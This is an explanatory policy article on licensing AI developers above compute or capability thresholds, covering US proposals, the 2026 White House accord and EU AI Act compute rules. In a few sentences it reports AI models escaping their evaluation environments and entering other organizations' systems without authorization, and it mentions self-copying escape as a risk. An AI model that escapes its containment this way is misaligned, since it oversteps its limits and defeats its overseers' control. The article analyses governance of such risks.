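# Licensing AI developers above a compute or capability threshold

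## What it means to license an AI developer

Licensing an AI developer means that the company needs permission from a public authority before it may train, use or release its most powerful AI models. Advocates usually want the requirement to apply only to companies and models above a measurable threshold. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to issue such licenses, but the United States still has no federal license. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators. Koonin points out in a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation that the order expressly rules out interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing. Federal policy therefore relies on large AI companies' own promises for most of their safety work. A license would make many of the same practices a legal condition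 of doing business.

### Four instruments that people confuse

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. In the United States, for example, a paramedic needs a state license to work, even if they hold a certificate from a private body (National Registry of EMTs, *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*).

A certification is a finding by a public or private assessor that a person, company or product meets a stated standard. It does not by itself give anyone a legal right to work. According to Hoober's (2026) testimony to the Vermont legislature, California has voluntary certification for massage therapists instead of a license. A therapist there who skips it can still work, but gives up a title and perhaps some customers. Lawmakers can also make certification a condition of a license, in which case an applicant who fails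 the assessment cannot legally do the work.

Registration puts a name and some facts on an official list. Since April 2021, massage therapists in Vermont have had to register to practice, but registering requires much less than passing a review of competence. Notification is a lighter requirement still. It is a duty to tell an authority that something has happened or soon will, without waiting for an answer. In most US states, for example, drivers who move must give the motor vehicle office their new address within a set number of days, but they don't need the office's approval to move.

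The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes licensing, certification and registration by whether the state reserves the job title and whether it reserves the work. Licensing reserves both, certification reserves only the title, and registration is required to do the work but doesn't reserve the title. Vermont's statutory definition of licensing ends with the sentence "Practice without a license is unlawful" (Justia, *2020 Vermont Statutes*, 2020).

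Whether a law is a licensing law depends on what happens to a company that proceeds without the credential, not on what the law calls it. Many states call their licensing of ambulance staff "certification", as the National Registry of EMTs warns, and AI bills can cause the same confusion. A bill that requires "registration" but forbids a release until an agency accepts the filing is a licensing bill.

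*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines licensing as a requirement to get government approval before activities such as developing or deploying an AI system. Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can do this well. A licensing regime needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies, and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, which would take months or years to build. At the time, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs were choosing government jobs. Guha and colleagues also worry that the burden would fall hardest on developers with little money, and that large companies asking for licensing may be seeking protection from competitors.

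Guha and colleagues prefer to start with incident reporting, light registration and private audits under government oversight. These measures cost less than licensing, and regulators would learn a good deal from them about what models do. But an agency that only receives information can learn that a model is dangerous and still have no power to block its release. The two sides disagree mostly about whether that power justifies the drawbacks of licensing.

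### The company or the model, and at what moment

An authority can regulate AI by licensing the developer or by approving each model. The first is like a driving license, which attaches to a person and covers every trip, and the second is like a roadworthiness inspection, which applies to one car.

An authority that licenses developers examines the organization, including who can access the model's files, who runs the safety tests, and whether those testers can stop a launch. A company that passes can release several models under one license, which saves time, but regulators must assume that a competent company produces acceptable models. Approving each model separately would catch an unacceptable model from a competent company, but it also forces regulators to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and developers change their models constantly. Guha and colleagues call defining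 which systems and updates fall under a rule exceedingly difficult. The two approaches can be combined. Even where the company holds the license, the requirement often takes effect for the whole company once it plans or builds a model above the threshold.

The other choice is timing. A license can apply before training, before the company uses the finished model internally, or before release to customers.

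If the authority decides before training, it has no model to test, so it can judge only the developer's record, plans and security, and must rely on a forecast of the model. But refusing a license at this stage costs the developer little, because it has not yet paid for the training run, and there is no model for anyone to steal or misuse. If the authority decides before release, it has test results and the best evidence it will get. By then, though, the developer has paid for the training run and wants to earn the money back, and it may have been using the model internally for months.

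A license that applied only at release would not govern how a company tests or uses a model it has not released. Recent incidents during testing make this internal use hard to leave out of a license. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have each admitted that models under test escaped the environments meant to contain them.

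### Compute, capability and company size

Most licensing proposals exempt nearly all developers, so they need a threshold that regulators can measure. The best-known threshold is an amount of training compute.

To train a model, computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Each adjustment takes many small calculations, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training run, regardless of how fast the machines perform them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take a little under twelve days.

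Compute is a popular choice of threshold because developers have to secure chips before they start training, so they know the figure early. But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do, which is the source of the danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could avoid the threshold by building several models just under it and combining their outputs, and that some smaller models are powerful enough to worry about.

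A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do in tests, for instance whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided. It measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but it is harder to apply, because somebody has to design the test, run it properly and decide what counts as a pass, and the model has to exist first. The choice of threshold is therefore limited by when the license is required. A license to begin training has to use planned compute, the results of earlier models, or some fact about the company, because the new model cannot be tested yet.

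A test based on the developer rather than its models usually uses company size, often measured by annual revenue. Accountants can apply it without knowing anything about AI, and it spares start-ups and university laboratories the paperwork. But size has no direct connection with danger, so the test exempts a small company with a dangerous model and may cover a large one with harmless models unless the law pairs size with another test.

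All of these measures are proxies for risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which regulators would measure directly if they could. Other industries do have risk limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI equivalent might cap how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably for AI, and a hard limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

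Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits indirectly. Regulators or companies first decide how much risk is tolerable. They then map how a model could lead to the harm, and work out which capability would push the risk past the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. That capability becomes the working threshold. Koessler and colleagues want companies to begin experimenting with this, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much. That seems right, and it supports some public role even if one doubts that a license is the best form for it.

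### What the developer would have to do

A threshold determines which developers the duty applies to. The large developers already do, in some form, much of what the duty would require.

The developer starts with a risk assessment that sets out how a model could contribute to serious harm and what would prevent it. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability tests, in which testers try to get the model to help with tasks such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Security of the model's weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or knowledge, and no later decision by a regulator can undo the theft.

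Incident reporting can catch problems that the tests missed. Guha and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's system for reporting harm from medicines, and argue that an AI version would need relatively few resources. They are warier of outside audits, in which an independent assessor checks the developer's claims, because an audit can become a formality when the standards are malleable and the developer pays for it. They propose government supervision of the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies.

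Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing staff who report a danger. It probably benefits more than the other practices from being legally binding, because an employee who doubts the company's good faith has little reason to trust its promise not to retaliate.

Developers set out many of these practices in safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks they test for and which safeguards each result requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, for example, ties specific model capabilities to specific safety measures. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also promised the White House in 2023 that they would test models internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity and share information about risks, as the law firm Akin reported in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*.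 At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a model's severe risks as intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

Koessler and colleagues found it unclear, however, whether the capability thresholds that companies had chosen kept risk to an acceptable level. A company can also rewrite its own framework. If its next model is about to cross a threshold, management can either add the required safeguard or move the threshold, and competition makes moving it tempting. A licensed company would need the authority's agreement to weaken any practice that was a condition of its license.

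### The White House accord of September 2026

The clearest recent example of such practices without legal force is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.) By Mascellino's account, Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Each company took on four commitments:

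1. To run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. To give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. To bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
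4. To have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

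The pledges had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. (The December accounts list SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, in xAI's place.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that day, according to the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

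On paper, this is a fair part of what a license would require, and a company that carries it out seriously will probably be safer. Three questions show how far it is from a license, and they also apply to any other statute, bill or approval regime in this field.

What triggers the duty? Here it is a signature. A seventh company with an equally capable model owes nothing, however much compute it used.

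The developer must show that its controls are "operating as intended", in the accord's words. The company itself decides what is intended, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as designed.

The companies write the minimum standards, and the accord gives no outsider the power to block a model's release. If an auditor finds a company's controls inadequate, the finding goes to a committee of the company's board, and the company may still release the model.

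## The first proposals for an AI developer license, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI developers more than three years before the company signed the White House accord, which leaves out that power. He testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, as Hendrix (2023) records in *Transcript*. He was blunter in reply to Senator John Kennedy, calling for a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). SecurityWeek reported that he thought the agency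 should block, for example, a model that could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

Several senators liked the idea of a federal AI agency, including Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something similar soon afterwards.

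Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Under her approach, a company using a model to screen job applicants might face strict rules, while one using the same model to write advertisements would face few. This works well when the harm comes from the use, but less well when a thief could copy the model and use it for any purpose, which was the sort of danger advocates of licensing had in mind.

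### The case for permission in advance

Two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the argument in detail. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) bases its argument on three properties of the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer has trouble preventing misuse. And models spread quickly, because people steal, leak or imitate them.

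Authorities usually enforce safety rules by investigating and punishing companies that break them. Anderljung and colleagues see value in penalties such as fines, public naming and exclusion from the market, but point out that these come "after the fact". A fine can deter a company that expects to be caught and can afford to pay, but it cannot retrieve model weights that strangers have already copied, and no fine would cover the damage from the worst outcomes. A license requirement has the authority check a company earlier, when refusing permission can still prevent the harm.

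The paper distinguishes two licenses. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely if it met safety standards and kept meeting them. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to the rule that companies can sell a drug only after proper testing.

A development license would apply earlier than a deployment license. The developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of risks and incidents, and had assessed the risks before starting a training run. The paper's reasons include that a model could be stolen or used internally before release, when a deployment license would not yet apply. Some developers may never release a model, and instead use it to create products that they sell.

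Governments sometimes require permission during research, though less often than before sale. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. People who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

Even so, Anderljung and colleagues did not ask for immediate licensing. They thought it "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk. The models then in use did not yet seem to them capable enough to severely threaten public safety. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards, better tests, reporting duties and expert staff. They admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to serve as a legal threshold.

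The paper's case for licensing was therefore conditional, and the condition looks closer to being met now. In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But better models don't provide the tests and expert regulators that the paper also called for first.

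### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published the first outline from members of Congress, a short framework for a future law. They led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. The framework's text appears in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The framework would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This is broader than Altman's proposal, since a facial recognition system can be far from the frontier. The framework sets no compute threshold or other numerical cutoff.

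Under the framework, a developer seeking a license would have to give an independent oversight body information about its models. It would also need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. These conditions mostly concern how a company works, so a developer could have all four programs and still produce a dangerous model. The framework does not specify what test result would justify refusing a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed that regulators would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm they wanted licensed companies to address.

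Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. The senators did not introduce their bill on advanced AI until 2025. Advocacy groups wrote the most detailed early licensing proposals.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan group in Washington, published a complete draft law in April 2024. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would create a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The AI blogger Zvi (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. By his reading, it sorts AI systems into four tiers:

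| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Those trained with at least 10^24 FLOP that don't belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month; report and stop training if the system scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
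| Extremely high concern | The agency would have 12 months to define these | The agency would have 30 months to write the deployment rules |

The compute figure is only a starting point. A system enters the high tier because of its capabilities, and the agency would review the thresholds for that tier every year.

Larkfield, a hypothetical company whose last model was among the best available, wants to train a successor with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the run would take about 46 days. The new model will probably be near the frontier, so Larkfield needs permits.

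Larkfield first applies for a hardware permit, which covers one collection of chips. It has to explain how it checks the identity of anyone who uses them and how it guards against hackers and physical theft. If it later adds a substantial number of chips, it must apply again.

The training application is harder. Larkfield must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, why those would be safe, and what theory it used to predict them. It also sets a compute budget and schedule, and explains how it would keep the model from escaping during training and how it would respond if the model's abilities differed from the forecast, such as by halting the run and telling the government.

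Three judges, chosen at random from the agency's pool, score the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve it, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse it. The score covers Larkfield's plans for insurance and incident reporting, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its resources and reputation. If the judges take all 60 days, Larkfield will wait longer for a decision than it will spend training the model.

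After training, the developer needs permission to possess the weights and then to deploy the model to a specified group of users. To deploy it, the developer must offer evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. The developer also needs plans to trace the model's use, monitor it and shut it down. The judges consider whether the model could help make biological weapons, hack computers, speed up AI research or copy itself. The developer must apply again if the model or its users change substantially.

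If the judges refuse, Larkfield can appeal to a board, which may review the case from scratch, and then to a court. If it knowingly trains the model after a refusal, the people responsible commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

Developers of specialized systems could instead use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Zvi doubts that image generators belong on the list. He thinks eligibility should depend mostly on a system's underlying capabilities, because a developer could describe a powerful general model as a narrow product.

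Besides issuing permits, the agency could require outside audits, limits on compute, liability insurance, or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. It would also track high-performance AI chips. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, or halt frontier development. The president could declare such an emergency for up to a year. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

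Zvi supports most of these aims but worries about the scoring. Larkfield could follow every written rule and still have no right to a permit, because the bill lets the agency set the pass mark and lets judges weigh reputation. Officials could use that freedom to stop a reckless company that had found a loophole, or to punish one they disliked. He also worries that the appeals protect companies from wrongful refusals, when the bill's main purpose is to prevent wrongful approvals.

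### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, published a shorter design with lower-level controls on computing power. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has American and British versions. In the American version, Congress would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator run by a bipartisan commission, and fees from the companies it regulates could fund it. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department.

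A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's planned run is twice that size, so it would have to apply before training. It would also have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use, and procedures for shutting the system down if the risk becomes unacceptable. The British version, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, adds that the plans must match what companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Neither version has a scoring system or a deadline for decisions, so Larkfield would know even less about its chances of getting a license than under the Center's bill.

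The compute license applies to cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. This threshold is for the machines' speed, not total training compute. Larkfield's chips can together perform 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, fifty times the threshold. Whoever runs them must track the hardware and, much as banks do, verify customers' identities.

This second threshold is surprisingly low. About 100 of Larkfield's chips would reach it, and a data center at the threshold would need more than three years at full speed to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. Setting it this low helps enforcement, because a developer could otherwise split a large run among several smaller data centers. But it would also require many organizations with no plans for a frontier model to get a license.

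The application license covers companies that build on a licensed model. A small firm that wanted to use Larkfield's model in software for hospitals would have to declare the purpose and the sector, and might still need approval from the health regulator. A submission would pass automatically if it closely resembled an existing license and brought no significant gain in capability.

ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that improves other AI, and systems that escape their designated environments. The bans would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. The ban on escapes would cover incidents like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have reported. Because of the ban on superintelligence, Larkfield could not get a license to build it by presenting a better safety plan.

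### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

A few weeks after Altman's testimony, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their first argument was that a government could not enforce it. Malicious developers would ignore the law, and finding them would require more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. They thought licensing could provide "a few years of time" at most.

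Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument was that licensing would let only a handful of companies legally build the best models. A security flaw in one company's model could then affect thousands of products. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, it could reject the same person for job after job. The licensed companies would also gain influence over public opinion, acceptable speech and policy. In policy debates, they could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the lobbying for licenses as itself a form of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the firms they govern. They preferred to have a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and evaluate advanced models.

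The two arguments partly conflict, because a license that everyone could evade would do little to protect incumbents. But they can both be partly right if honest start-ups obey the law while criminals evade it, which would be bad for both competition and safety.

Advocates usually reply that a threshold spares small developers. Altman said that oversight should fall mostly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply.

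Falcon, one of the most capable open models in mid-2023, is a useful test of the reply. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, its developer used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run could not have used more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under the Center's threshold of 10^24 and far under ControlAI's 10^25. But together the chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second, just enough that their operator would need ControlAI's compute license.

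The Center for AI Policy (2025) later announced a new version of its proposal with a much higher threshold, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI with limited applications. Universities and nearly all start-ups would have nothing to file. Independent auditors would certify a frontier system's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

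The exemption answers the worry about small companies better than the worry about competition. The threat to the leaders comes from companies rich enough to cross the threshold for the first time, not from exempt start-ups. Such a company would lack the lawyers, the regulatory record and the reputation that the 2024 bill directed judges to consider. ControlAI's application license has a different problem, because it covers small firms that only build on somebody else's model.

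### Open models and university research

The threshold also gives less protection to people who work with powerful models they did not train. Many academics and small companies depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After releasing the weights, the developer cannot reliably monitor users, stop them from altering the model or shut down every copy.

The Center's 2024 bill calls for plans to do those things. Zvi concludes that an open model in the high-concern tier would fail most of the deployment criteria. He thinks this is the right outcome if the model is that dangerous. He criticizes the bill for avoiding the point with a request that officials weigh the risks and benefits of openness fairly. An opponent of licensing could accept his reading of the bill and conclude, unlike him, that Congress should reject it.

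Neil Chilson argued in *Reason* magazine that the bill would regulate harmless weather forecasting and force open-source projects to track their users. Green-Lowe replied that the bill exempts weather models, waives application fees for open-source projects and directs regulators not to disadvantage them. Zvi reads the exemption as the two-page form, so a forecaster covered by the permit rules might still have to file something. The fee waiver doesn't help open developers much either, because their difficulty is that they cannot promise to recall a model.

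Critics also objected on constitutional grounds. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the permits a "system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech in advance.

### Licensing before there are agreed tests

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) judge a rule by whether compliance is possible and whether it would reduce the harm the rule targets. They doubt that licensing passes either test. The same model can draft emails, write software and answer questions about viruses, so regulators would need a safety standard that works without knowing how people will use it. In an earlier policy brief, Guha and colleagues warned that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test involves value judgments and may sometimes be technically infeasible.

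Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as an example. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given students information relevant to starting a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They argue that if a model adds little to what people can already find, the government may do more good by controlling laboratories and the suppliers of materials. Because the comparison used chatbots from 2023, it doesn't show how much a current model would help. An examiner should still ask what a model adds to existing sources before refusing it a license.

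In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that under an approval system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, regulators would struggle to define the product they were approving and would face risks whose probabilities nobody knows.

The advocates had two replies. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that the standards were immature, and wanted governments to develop them with researchers, companies and civil society before licensing anyone. The Center's 2024 bill would instead create the agency first and let it write the criteria, then update them at least once a year. Waiting for standards could leave the government unable to block a dangerous model, while starting the agency without them means the first applicants might spend a fortune on a model before they learn the criteria for approval. The advocates answered this objection less convincingly than the one about small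 developers, because raising the threshold exempts more developers but doesn't improve the test for those still above it.

### Altman's change of position

In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on AI competitiveness. President Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority, and Altman's message had changed along with the politics. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he called prior government approval of models "disastrous". The summary in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* instead applies the word to a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Government approval would be a license, but a vetting requirement might leave the decision with the company, so he may have been rejecting something milder than what he had proposed in 2023.

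Altman still asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). He also suggested that the industry could work out the right standards on its own (IAPP, *A view from DC*, 2025). Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* speculates that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That is plausible, but competition from China was also a much larger part of the discussion than it had been two years earlier.

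OpenAI has since moved partway back toward government oversight. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal blueprint that the company published in June 2026. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks for model evaluations, transparency reports and third-party audits, and proposes using government purchasing to encourage compliance. In September, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", Axios reported. Neither the blueprint nor the review amounts to the agency he described in 2023, which could have refused OpenAI permission to continue.

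The Center for AI Policy kept its permit requirement while narrowing the group of companies that would need a permit. In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center acknowledged that its bill was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, and offered to let lawmakers use small parts of it without crediting the Center.

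## The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union put a compute threshold into binding law while US lawmakers were still debating proposals. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, test those models and reduce the risks they find. Developers don't need prior approval, but a year later the Commission gained powers to inspect models, fine their developers and take models off the market. These powers bring the system closer to licensing than a notification requirement alone would.

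The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough cutoff for models that generate language, images or video. A chess program trained with ten times that much compute would not qualify, because it only plays chess. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

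Developers of most general-purpose models have only documentation and copyright duties. The safety duties apply to a smaller class, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Commission alone enforces both sets of rules, through its AI Office.

### A presumption about the most advanced models

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have such capabilities.

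The underlying test is therefore a capability threshold, with compute as a proxy. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

The two tests can diverge because the Commission expects the level of "high impact" to rise as models get better, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. The text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the compute used for GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a leading model of 2023 already used twice the threshold. As training runs grow, the same threshold will cover more developers who are well behind the leaders.

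*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, proposes using compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues do, and having a way to update the threshold. The Act's text provides for both. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", but leaves the Commission to judge when that is.

### Counting the operations

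A developer can estimate its training compute from the model or from the chips. For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four.

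For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold, so it would bring safety duties under EU rules, but it is less than two-fifths of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The model would pass the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through the training run.

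The approximation works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate the total.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The 46-day estimate for Larkfield, the hypothetical company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was based on chips running at peak speed. At 50 percent of peak, a figure the Commission uses in its own examples, the run would take about 93 days, and Larkfield would pass the EU threshold halfway through.

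The harder question is which computing to include. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions:

| Computing used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including data it throws away |
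| Training another model whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a helper model that scores this one's answers | No |

If Larkfield's older model generates 100 practice problems and Larkfield trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Leaving out safety tests is sensible, since otherwise a careful developer could cross the threshold by testing more. The exception for parent models is harder to defend, because a small model can inherit much of its ability from a large one.

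The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. This margin hardly matters for a model at 3.8 × 10^25, but it makes the threshold slightly imprecise for models close to it.

### Two weeks to notify

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run, so the deadline for a planned run as large as Larkfield's can pass before training starts. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total compute, including any later fine-tuning.

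The notice can be short. Larkfield would report its compute to two significant figures, as 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it reached the estimate. It can then start training, whereas the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have made it wait for a decision.

Larkfield may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The best evidence would be actual or forecast test results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The safety duties continue to apply in the meantime.

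The Commission won't accept the argument that a powerful model is safe because of its safeguards. If it did, a company could use its safeguards to leave the systemic-risk class, and would then have no duty under these rules to maintain them. That would be worse than a rule that may seem harsh on a careful developer.

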